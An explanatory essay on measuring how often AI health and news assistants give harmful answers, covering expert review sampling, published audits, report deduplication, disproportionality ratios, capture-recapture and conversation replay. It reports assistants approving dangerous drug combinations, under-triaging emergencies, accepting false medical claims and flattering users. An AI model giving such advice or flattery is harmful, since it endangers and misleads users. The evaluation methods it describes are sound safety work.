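Even a perfect classifier could count only dangerous answers and not the injuries they cause, because the transcript doesn't show whether the man took the ibuprofen. Later conversations sometimes contain the missing information. Two weeks after asking about ibuprofen, the man might start a new chat and ask why his hands are shaking. Neither chat alone would look like a failure, but a pharmacist who saw both would suspect the cause. The company could search for people who asked about a medicine and later about a symptom of an interaction, and check whether this happens more often than among people who asked about other medicines. Some of the matches would be coincidences.

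Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Anthropic suggests studying patterns in individual users' conversations because its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss problems that develop over time. It also keeps Claude conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers had to use rated conversations to study trends. If tax advice leads to a penalty a year and a half later, a company that deletes its logs after a few months will no longer have a record of the advice.

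### Privacy and access to the logs

Linking a person's chats over months would reveal far more about them than reading one answer. Somebody who asks about lithium has probably disclosed a psychiatric illness. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research showing that removing names doesn't reliably prevent others from identifying people.

Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations, is meant to protect users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues used it to read summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual ones. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in tests with synthetic medical chats that tools of this kind can still leak individuals' medical details.

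Protecting privacy also makes rare failures harder to find. Clio discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. If 12 people a month asked about taking lithium with ibuprofen, Clio might drop their conversations or put them in a large group labeled "questions about painkillers". The company could search narrowly for dangerous drug combinations and let a few pharmacists, bound by confidentiality, read only the matching answers. It should tell users about this in advance and record who reads what.

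People outside the company that runs an assistant usually can't read its conversation logs, so a librarian or doctor who suspects that it keeps making the same mistake can't check how often it does. Potts and Sudhof had to use WildChat because they knew of no comparable public data from the newest models. WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish their chats, so they may have asked fewer private questions than other people. Microsoft's policy required Chen and colleagues to leave out the actual numbers of incidents.

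A company that studies its own logs can also choose what to study and publish. Two of the four researchers on the Claude study work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the study's rates against the conversations. They can still use its published prompts and rating scales to repeat the study with another assistant, if that assistant's maker gives them access.

Annamalai and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. An outside audit commissioned for the pilot failed to identify any users, though Annamalai and colleagues think it assumed too weak an attacker.

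The medicines company could offer pharmacists and drug regulators a similar service. A pharmacist who had seen two patients with lithium poisoning could ask how many users had mentioned lithium and ibuprofen together, and how often the assistant had approved the combination. The company could provide both counts without sharing any transcripts. The pharmacist would still have to trust the company to count correctly, unless an independent auditor could run the same search.

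## Having experts check a sample of answers

Only people who understand medicines can check whether the log classifier catches 80% of the assistant's dangerous answers, because lay people rate good and bad medical answers similarly. These experts have to read some answers that the classifier flagged and some that it passed and nobody complained about.

### Setting up the review

Reviewers need a definition of harm before they read any answers. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide a good procedure to copy. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, they asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 150 questions about lung and breathing problems. They scored accuracy and safety separately, because an answer can explain a disease correctly and still tell the patient to wait too long. They defined a *major safety error*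 as one that could reasonably change what a patient does and raise the risk of serious harm, even if the answer also advised consulting a doctor.

Before any model answered, five clinicians agreed on what a good answer to each question had to contain, which warning signs it had to mention and how urgently the patient needed care. That way, nobody could adjust the standards to fit the answers. The medicines company can't do this for a million questions, but a pharmacist could read each sampled question and note what a safe answer needs before looking at the assistant's reply.

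The company should then draw the sample at random and hide anything that might sway the reviewers. Xiao and colleagues removed the models' names, formatting and timestamps, and shuffled the answers. The company should also hide the user's rating and the classifier's result, and mix flagged and unflagged answers, because a pharmacist who knows an answer was flagged will look harder for a mistake. Reviewers should still see everything the user said about their health.

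Two physicians in the study judged every answer independently. They first practiced on 70 answers to other questions, which exposed ambiguities in the scoring manual. If they later disagreed about a major safety error, the urgency of care or whether an answer was acceptable, a third, more senior physician decided. The two settled smaller differences by discussion.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, whose formula is:

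kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Allowing for chance agreement matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose two pharmacists read the same 1,000 answers and each marks two as dangerous, with no overlap. They agree on 99.6% of the answers. Two people who each marked two answers at random would agree about as often, so kappa is roughly zero. The physicians in Xiao and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.91 for major safety errors.

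### How many answers to read

If the company picks 1,000 of the month's million answers at random, it should expect to find two dangerous ones. It will find none about one time in seven, even if the pharmacists miss nothing.

A sample may contain no dangerous answers even if the system sometimes gives them. If a share *p* of all answers is dangerous, the chance that *n* random answers include no dangerous one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about three. By this *rule of three*, if experts check *n* answers and find no dangerous ones, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 1,000 answers that is 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers a month if the system gives a million.

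The rule also helps in reading published studies. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports that, of 44 answers about a wrist injury, eight were inaccurate or misleading and none were potentially harmful. By the rule, up to about 7% of such answers could still be harmful, and even that limit assumes that the 44 answers, which came from four chatbots, are one random sample.

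Experts can find mistakes much faster by checking flagged answers. About 14% of the classifier's 11,580 flags are right, so 200 flagged answers should include about 28 dangerous ones. At three minutes each, a pharmacist could read all 200 in ten hours. But the pharmacist couldn't learn from these 28 what the classifier misses. The other 988,420 answers contain the 400 dangerous ones it did not flag, about one in 2,500.

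A small sample of unflagged answers won't show how well the classifier works. A sample of 1,000 would include no dangerous answers two times out of three. If it included none, the classifier could still be missing almost 3,000 dangerous answers a month, by the rule of three. The company could not tell whether the classifier catches nearly all dangerous answers or only about a third.

Suppose the pharmacists read 5,000 unflagged answers and find two dangerous ones. To estimate the total number of dangerous answers, the company multiplies the dangerous share found in each of the two groups (*strata*) by that group's size, then adds the results.

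| Group | Answers in the month | Answers read | Dangerous ones found | Estimated dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,580 | 200 | 28 | 1,620 |
| Unflagged | 988,420 | 5,000 | 2 | 400 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 5,200 | 30 | 2,020 |

Applying the sample's raw rate of 30 in 5,200 to the whole month would give about 5,800 dangerous answers, almost three times too many, because flagged answers make up a much larger share of the sample than of the month's answers. The combined estimate avoids this error and is about as precise as one from 12,500 answers chosen at random. It also puts the classifier's sensitivity at 80%, since 1,620 of the estimated 2,020 dangerous answers were flagged.

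The estimate of 400 is weak because it rests on only two answers. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 1,400. The company could narrow this range by having experts read more unflagged answers about combining medicines, where mistakes are more common, as long as it treats those answers as a third group and weights the results by that group's size.

### ChatGPT Health and simulated emergencies

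OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers health guidance, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers began testing whether it recommends the right urgency of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes the test. The researchers turned 60 invented cases into 960 prompts by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on someone's false reassurance or alarm, and whether there were obstacles to getting care. ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini thinking.

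Three physicians had independently chosen the right level of care for each case, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department, and their agreement was high (kappa of 0.90). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of the same four levels, so nobody had to grade its answers. But this restriction ruled out the more hedged advice it might give in an ordinary chat.

ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). These responses covered only two conditions. It made this mistake in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a further test with stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, it made the mistake in none of 128 responses. Across both sets of responses, the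 share was 17%.

Neither percentage estimates how many real emergencies ChatGPT Health misses, but the study does show a weakness in emergencies that are still developing. In the asthma case, the model's explanations mentioned an early sign of respiratory failure and then downplayed it.

It also found a fault that no single user could have noticed. One invented patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only his symptoms, but in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results.

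### Health questions that invite misinformation

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published another audit in BMJ Open in April 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) summarizes the design. The researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects, including cancer and vaccines, using the versions available in February 2025. They worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or inadvisable treatments. Two experts in each subject rated the answers.

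HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that experts rated almost half of the 250 answers (49.6%) problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. The highly problematic answers were about one in five of all answers, and about 40% of the problematic ones. Cha's news article, *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, instead reports that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous.

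These rates apply to questions chosen to cause trouble, and to chatbots that are now nearly two years old.

### News answers in 14 languages

The largest of these audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters chose 30 questions from their audiences' search engine queries, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, they put these to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity (model versions not reported for the last two). In all, 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

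They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others.

But the ranking depends on what counts as a failure. Gemini's total was so high because 72% of its answers had sourcing problems, which included giving no direct source. Journalists found significant problems with factual accuracy in 14% of Gemini's answers, the lowest rate of the four, and in 20% of ChatGPT's. Accuracy matters more than sourcing when readers will believe a claim without checking it.

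Editors at each broadcaster then checked whether evidence supported each significant issue. This helps remove unfounded criticism but is poor at finding errors the journalists overlooked. The broadcasters also asked for answers that used their own reporting where possible, which most users don't do. They also have an interest in how AI companies treat their work.

In July 2026, when the answers were more than a year old, the EBU was still citing the 45% figure (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Assistants had already improved in the BBC's own evaluations, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) describes a newer test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China,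 Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, warns that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories by leaving out context. This is a reason to score context separately from factual accuracy, as the broadcasters did.

### Posed questions and real conversations

The questions in these audits were tidier than many that real patients ask. Xiao and colleagues started with 228 questions and dropped 30 because they lacked necessary medical facts or depended on scans or test results that weren't available, and another ten because the clinicians could not settle on a stable correct answer. Real patients do ask such questions, and the trial by Bean and colleagues found that they also leave out symptoms.

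The mix of posed questions also usually differs from the mix that real users ask. A third of Xiao and colleagues' questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in four of its 50 answers about emergencies and one of its 100 other answers, or 3.3% overall. If only 2% of real questions were about emergencies, the same error rates for each type would give an overall rate of about 1.1% (2% × 8% + 98% × 1%).

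Using questions from real patients helps only partly. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that used such questions and found that 5% to 13% of answers from older models were unsafe. But sending each question as a single message leaves out the rest of the conversation. If a model asks which medicines the patient takes, a real patient can reply, whereas Xiao and colleagues scored only the first response.

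A company needs to check both a random sample of real conversations and the assistant's answers to questions posed by experts. Only the random sample can show how often the assistant gives dangerous answers, but experts can ask about dangers that the sample would probably miss. If users ask ten questions a month about a rare and deadly drug combination, a random sample of 5,200 answers will almost certainly include no answers to them, whereas a pharmacist can ask the question 50 times in an afternoon.

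### Combining benchmarks, automated raters and experts

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, propose a way to divide the work. Most of them are employees of Google, which makes Gemini. They start from what people are trying to do, such as checking symptoms or understanding a new diagnosis, and list what could go wrong in each case. They then test accuracy, safety and usefulness with three methods:

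- **Benchmarks** are sets of questions with fixed answers, like a medical exam. They are cheap to run, but the questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and they look little like real conversations.
- **Autoraters** are AI models that grade free-text answers against written criteria. They can grade far more answers than people can, but they tend to favor long ones.
- **Expert reviewers** follow similar criteria and also try to provoke failures. They are the slowest of the three, and their judgments are the standard for checking the autoraters.

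A company would use all three methods while building the model, while turning it into a product and after release. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints are unlikely to be enough after release, partly because people change what they ask as they get used to a model. The company should use what it learns from monitoring to plan its next round of tests.

A benchmark could test the medicines assistant on known drug interactions. An autorater could grade thousands of conversations in which a simulated patient mentions lithium only if the assistant asks about other medicines. After release, pharmacists could read their sample every month and turn each new kind of mistake into a benchmark question.

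The proposal leaves clinicians and developers to agree on pass marks for each product instead of setting universal ones. It also contains no trial showing that the combination finds more harm than a simpler review.

### Disagreement, cost and mistakes by reviewers

Experts often disagree. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. Xiao and colleagues achieved much better agreement, probably partly through clear definitions and practice, but dropping questions without a stable answer may also have helped.

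The company can publish the disagreement along with the estimate. Suppose both pharmacists call 22 of the 200 flagged answers dangerous and disagree about another 12. The third pharmacist judges six of those 12 dangerous, which gives the 28 in the table. Counting only the 22 would give an estimate of about 1,270 dangerous answers among the month's flags, and counting all 34 would give about 1,970.

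It is fair to object to the cost of a second full reading, since one pharmacist needs 260 hours to read 5,200 answers and a second reading would double that. The second pharmacist could instead read the 200 flagged answers, the two dangerous unflagged ones and a random tenth of the rest, which would take about 35 hours. If the second pharmacist found dangerous answers that the first had passed, the company should pay for the full second reading.

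Wrong answers may also fool experts. In an experiment described earlier, physicians were far more likely to accept wrong advice when its citation seemed to support it. Reviewers should therefore check drug combinations in a reference work, not in the sources the assistant offers. The company can measure how much they miss by adding known errors to the sample. If it planted 50 dangerous answers and the pharmacists caught 45, they would probably be missing about a tenth of the real ones too, and the estimate should rise from 2,020 to about 2,240. This correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

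Some harm depends on facts that the transcript lacks. If the man with back pain takes lithium but never mentions it, a pharmacist will see an ordinary answer about ibuprofen. The pharmacist can still judge whether the assistant should have asked about other medicines, so the scoring form needs a code for "safe only if the user takes nothing else." To find out how often the missing fact matters, the company could ask some users for a list of their medicines and permission to use it. Pharmacists would grade the answers those users received, once without the list and once with it.

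### Testing whether AI helps the reviewers

An AI model can help by deciding which answers experts read. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that several independent AI checks could clear low-risk answers and send the uncertain ones to clinicians. However, the AI might clear bad answers because they sound professional. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a study in which 20 models went along with false medical claims about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual language and 46% of the time when they were in formal clinical language. The company should therefore keep sending experts a random sample of the answers the AI cleared, just as it does with unflagged answers.

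A high accuracy score alone does not justify trusting the AI. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, had GPT-4o sort Reddit posts by subject, checked 150 of its labels by hand and found 97% accuracy. This check is sensible when each category is fairly common. But 150 random answers from the medicines assistant would usually include no dangerous ones, and a model that approved all million answers, including the dangerous ones, would be 99.8% accurate.

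An AI model can also show reviewers its opinion of each answer. To test whether this helps, the company could collect 100 dangerous and 300 harmless answers, classified by a panel that worked without AI. It would then assign each answer at random to reviewers who see the AI's opinion and reviewers who don't, and record how long they take and how many harmless answers they wrongly reject. The results for the dangerous answers might look like this:

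| Dangerous answers | Found by experts alone | Found by experts who saw the AI's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 85 that the AI recognized | 68 | 83 |
| 15 that the AI missed | 12 | 5 |
| All 100 | 80 | 88 |

With the AI's help, the experts find 88 dangerous answers instead of 80. But they find only five of the 15 that the AI missed, down from 12 without its help, because its approval reassured them. If the classifier makes the same mistakes as this AI, it also fails to flag those 15 answers, and the experts were the company's best chance of finding them.

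The company could try to keep both benefits by having experts record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, then reconsider only the answers where the two verdicts differ. Having a third group of reviewers in the same experiment work this way would show whether they still find the 12 and how much longer they take.

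## Deciding whether scattered reports show a real failure

In one month, the company behind the medicines assistant receives six reports about lithium and painkillers, some through the reporting form and others from pharmacies that ask every client about AI. The company had decided in advance to investigate after three such reports. Its staff now have to find out how many people the reports concern, whether the assistant's answers harmed them, and whether it would still give those answers.

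### Turning reports into cases

The six reports concern only three people. The man with shaky hands, his wife and his pharmacist each reported his case, another user sent the same form twice, and the remaining report concerns a third person.

Drug-safety databases contain many such duplicates. In *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) analyzed reports to the FDA about two lung drugs. When several records had the same case number, they kept only the one the FDA had received most recently. That rule would miss duplicates with different case numbers, such as separate reports from a wife and a pharmacist. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) write that there is no agreed best method for handling duplicates and that some will probably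 remain after cleaning, so somebody should also look through the reports.

An AI company can often identify duplicate reports from the attached conversations, because two reports with the same conversation concern the same answer. Without a transcript, staff can compare ages, medicines and dates. They should merge duplicates instead of deleting them, since a patient's wife, for example, may have reported details the patient left out, such as when the shaking began. They should also record everyone who reported each case, because the overlap between sources is useful later.

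Staff then *code* each case, which means translating it into standard terms that a computer can count. This is needed because one user may write "shaky hands" and another "trembling" for the same symptom. Wang and colleagues had to search for one drug under four names, and they used MedDRA, a medical dictionary with a standard term for each reaction. The company needs codes for the user's symptoms and also for the assistant's mistakes, such as "approved a dangerous combination" or "did not ask about other medicines".

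Codes that are too narrow can hide a pattern. If staff split 12 reports about drug interactions evenly among six codes, each code has only two. A code as broad as "bad medical advice" would lump the lithium cases with complaints about vitamins. It is best to settle the codes before counting, because someone who already suspects a lithium problem may define a code to fit that suspicion. Staff should also keep the reporters' own words in case they need to recode the cases.

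### Comparing one assistant's reports with the others'

*Disproportionality analysis* identifies complaints that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose an independent body has collected 200 reports of all kinds about the medicines assistant and 3,000 about other assistants.

| | Drug interactions | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines assistant | 12 (*a*) | 188 (*b*) | 200 |
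| Other assistants | 30 (*c*) | 2,970 (*d*) | 3,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the complaint's share of one product's reports by its share of all the others':

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (12 / 200) / (30 / 3,000) = 6% / 1% = 6

If the medicines assistant's reports had the same mix as the others', only two of the 200 would concern drug interactions. Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual conditions for taking notice: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from those expected if both groups had the same mix. Here it is about 32, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

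Duplicate reports could still explain the result. If the 12 reports came from only four people, the ratio would fall to 2.1 and chi-square to about 1, below the threshold.

A high ratio is only a reason to read the reports. Cutroneo and colleagues call it a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a full safety signal only if a new causal link seems likely enough to justify further investigation. Many high ratios occur by chance because analysts calculate so many ratios. If an analyst tests 1,000 pairs of assistants and complaints, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by accident, about 50 will. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests and accepted a result only if four different formulas agreed.

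The company can establish that an answer was wrong without disproportionality analysis. For example, a pharmacist who reads one conversation in which the assistant approves ibuprofen for a man on lithium can identify the error in minutes. The analysis is more useful when there is no transcript, or when nobody knows yet what to look for.

### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio compares reports with other reports and doesn't account for how many questions the assistants answered. Suppose the medicines assistant answered 10 million questions and all the others combined also answered 10 million. The medicines assistant would then have received 1.2 reports about drug interactions per million questions, and the others 3. Its ratio is still 6 because it receives so few reports about anything else.

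The ratio can also rise when nothing has got worse. If the company fixed a billing fault that had caused 100 of the 200 reports, interactions would make up 12 of the remaining 100, and the ratio would double to 12. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using such ratios to decide which of two drugs is safer.

Reports from social media have the same limitation. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit posts in which mentions of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone following the posts could have spotted this increase almost immediately, but without data on actual use, they could not have known how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase.

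The reports an assistant gets also depend on what people use it for. The medicines assistant will get more reports about drug interactions than an assistant for programmers, even if it answers well. Suppose 160 of its 200 reports concern medicines, compared with 300 of the 3,000 about other assistants. Among the medicine reports, drug interactions account for 12 of 160 (7.5%) and 30 of 300 (10%), so the ratio is 0.75 and there is no longer a signal.

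This narrower comparison is fairer, but it can hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The drug stands out when compared with all other drugs, but it may not when compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. Similarly, if every assistant wrongly approves taking ibuprofen with lithium, none will stand out. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full comparison and using narrower ones as a check.

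A common complaint can also hide a rare one, an effect drug-safety researchers call *masking*. If an update makes the medicines assistant crash and 1,000 people complain, the 12 reports about interactions now make up only 1% of the 1,200 total. The ratio, which was 6, falls to 1, although the assistant's advice is as dangerous as before.

Masking can also come from reports about other products. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* studied reports of bone death outside the jaw. In 58% of the cases, the suspected drugs included drugs that slow bone loss or HIV drugs that had been the subject of lawsuits. These cases made the reaction look so common that the median reporting odds ratio (a measure similar to the PRR) for 34 control drugs was only 0.16. Removing the reports about these two drug groups raised the median to 0.38.

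That is an extreme example. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. But collections of AI reports are much smaller, so a single scandal could easily dominate one. Analysts should recalculate the ratios without the reports about any dominant complaint.

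### When publicity brings in reports

In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the reports of side effects that followed. Before any media coverage, the national center received six reports a month. During four months when television news ran stories about patients who felt worse, it received 79 a month. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

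Drug-safety researchers call this *stimulated reporting* or notoriety bias. MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. But some patients may have had the same symptoms for months and only learned from television that they could report them, and a count of reports can't distinguish these cases from nocebo effects.

A study of the weight-loss and diabetes drug semaglutide shows how to test for stimulated reporting, where publicity prompts more reports. Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, compared reports about semaglutide with reports about dulaglutide, a similar drug. The odds that a report mentioned a panic attack were 5.1 times as high for semaglutide, or 2.8 times after adjusting for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug. In reports from before July 2023, when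 the European Medicines Agency began a widely noticed safety review, the adjusted odds were 1.4 times as high, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 and 42.0 of every 10,000 in 2023–2024.

Publicity is a good explanation for that jump, but the earlier data don't rule out a real effect. There were so few early reports of panic attacks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 2.8. Publicity can also increase reports of a real problem. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* examined the wider family of drugs and also found a rise after the European review began. When it used only reports from health professionals, key signals such as suicidal thoughts remained and were stronger. This is some evidence of a real problem, although news coverage may also influence what health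 professionals report.

Publicity often has no visible effect on the number of reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA safety alert. For 43 of them, the researchers could also compare reporting after the real alert with reporting after a sham alert, an invented one dated 15 months earlier. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. However, the months after a sham alert were also the months before a real one, when rising reports may have prompted the FDA to act. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of the real alerts. Most of the researchers also worked for a company that analyzes these reports, so they had an interest in showing that the data are reliable.

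A news story could either create or hide a signal about the medicines assistant. In these invented examples, the assistant's answers stay exactly the same:

| News story | Interaction reports: medicines assistant | Interaction reports: others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 200 | 30 of 3,000 | 6 |
| The medicines assistant's advice on drug interactions; 40 more people report it | 52 of 240 | 30 of 3,000 | 22 |
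| A leak of its users' data; 500 people complain | 12 of 700 | 30 of 3,000 | 1.7 |
| A rival's advice on drug interactions; 300 more people report the rival | 12 of 200 | 330 of 3,300 | 0.6 |

News about one product can also prompt reports about its competitors. Cutroneo and colleagues mention reports of muscle breakdown with other statins after the manufacturer of the statin cerivastatin withdrew it.

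AI companies have an advantage here because publicity can change how a patient feels, but it can't change an old transcript. If a woman reads a newspaper story about an assistant's advice on lithium and finds the same advice in her own chat from March, her report is good evidence even though the story prompted it. The company should record the dates of both the conversation and the report, and ask whether she was seeking advice or testing the assistant after reading the story. Dai and colleagues found that some of the posts about ChatGPT's flattery came from people who had deliberately provoked it.

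### Do reports peak early?

Reports about an assistant may fall a year or two after its launch even if it has not become safer. Drug-safety researchers have long suspected that this happens with new drugs. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how British reports of adverse reactions to a group of anti-inflammatory drugs rose for two years after approval and then declined, a pattern now known as the *Weber effect*. British guidelines at the time told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years. Weber thought that the decline was in reports of mild reactions, and that reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant.

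The Weber effect does not seem to be general. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 334,984 reports about 62 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then stayed level. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough later data showed a clear decline. The study had no data on how many people took each drug, so a level count could still mean fewer reports per patient if use was growing. In *Diverging Safety Signals*, a more recent study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, one drug followed Weber's pattern.

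Reports about an AI model may not peak early, and a fall in reports does not necessarily mean that a fault has been fixed, because users may have got used to the model's faults. The company can reduce this problem by comparing versions at the same age, such as over each version's first six weeks, and by dividing the number of reports by the number of questions users asked.

### Estimating how many cases nobody reported

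Investigators can estimate the total number of cases from two incomplete lists by checking how much the lists overlap. This method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that in one year users report 50 cases in which someone became ill after following the medicines assistant's advice. Pharmacists and other advisers find 40 cases, and four people are on both lists. If the advisers' cases are typical, users reported four in 40, or 10%, of all cases. Since users reported 50 cases, the total should be about 500:

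total = (50 × 40) / 4 = 500

This simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

total = (51 × 41) / 5 − 1 ≈ 417

The two lists contain 86 different people, so about 331 cases are on neither. This estimate is very rough, because chance could easily have produced an overlap of two or seven instead of four, and the corrected estimate of total cases would then have been 696 or 260. Staff can also undercount the overlap by failing to recognize that two reports concern the same person, as may have happened in the Canadian study of skin reactions.

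The method also assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. Publicity can break this assumption. Suppose a television story prompts 20 more people who became ill to report the assistant and also see an adviser. Users have now reported 70 cases, advisers have found 60, and 24 people are on both lists. The corrected estimate falls to 172, although the number of people who became ill hasn't changed and the company knows about 20 more of them.

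Publicity leads people to consult professionals. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* describes a surge in patients with headaches at a German emergency room after reports that a COVID-19 vaccine might cause rare blood clots in the brain. The company could limit this problem by using only cases that came in before the story.

Some cases cannot appear on either list. Suppose another 600 people became ill but blamed stress or age, never reported anything and never told an adviser about the assistant. The true total is now about 1,000, but the two lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 417. A third list would help only if it came from a source that can find these people, such as a hospital that asks everyone with a high lithium level about AI use.

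### Judging what caused the harm

For each case, staff have to ask whether the assistant gave dangerous advice and whether that advice made the user ill. The first question is usually easier. The second is like asking whether a drug caused a reaction. Specialists have established questions for that, such as those in the Naranjo scale, which Melamed and colleagues applied to individual cases, but no single method is the accepted standard. Cutroneo and colleagues stress the written account in each report because it can include the patient's medical history and the order of events.

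The usual questions need some changes before they fit an assistant:

| Question | About a drug | About an assistant's answer | The man on lithium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the reaction start after the first dose? | Did the user act after reading the answer? | He asked on Monday, bought ibuprofen on Tuesday and had shaky hands two weeks later |
| Other explanations | Could an illness or another drug be responsible? | Would the user have done the same anyway? | Had he taken ibuprofen before? Had his lithium dose gone up? |
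| Dose | Was the reaction worse at higher doses? | How often did the assistant give the advice, and how fully did the user follow it? | It approved ibuprofen twice, and he took it every day |
| Stopping | Did the reaction fade when the patient stopped the drug? | Did the problem fade when the user stopped following the advice? | The shaking and his lithium level fell after he stopped taking ibuprofen |
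| Re-exposure | Did the reaction return with a new dose? | Does the assistant give the same answer again? | Staff can replay his question |

*Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists*, a study of hair loss, argues that records of what happened when patients stopped and restarted a drug could indirectly inform judgments about cause. Doctors can't give a patient a dangerous drug again just to test a theory, but the company can replay a question to its AI model hundreds of times without harming anyone.

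A successful replay proves that the assistant gives the bad advice, but not that the man believed it or that ibuprofen caused the shaking. To establish those, the staff need his account and, ideally, a blood test.

### Replaying the conversation

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can sometimes get a safe answer and sometimes a dangerous one. If the model gives the dangerous answer 5% of the time, a test of 20 replays will miss it more than a third of the time, and a test of 60 will miss it about one time in 20. Failing to reproduce an answer therefore doesn't mean the user made it up, especially if the company has the original transcript.

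The replay should also use everything the assistant had when it answered: the earlier messages, the system prompt, any web pages it found, and anything saved from the user's other chats, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the man once told the assistant that he hates long answers full of warnings, and it saved that preference. An employee who types his question into a new account won't see the effect of that preference. The invented results below show how much this could matter.

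| Test | Replays | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| The version he used, with his saved preference | 60 | 21 |
| The version he used, without it | 60 | 3 |
| The current version, with it | 60 | 18 |
| The corrected version, with it | 1,500 | 0 |

An employee who asked the question ten times from a new account would probably see no dangerous answers. The preference is a likely cause, since it raises the rate of dangerous answers from 5% to 35%. Staff need the man's permission to use his saved information, or they can write an artificial profile with the same preference.

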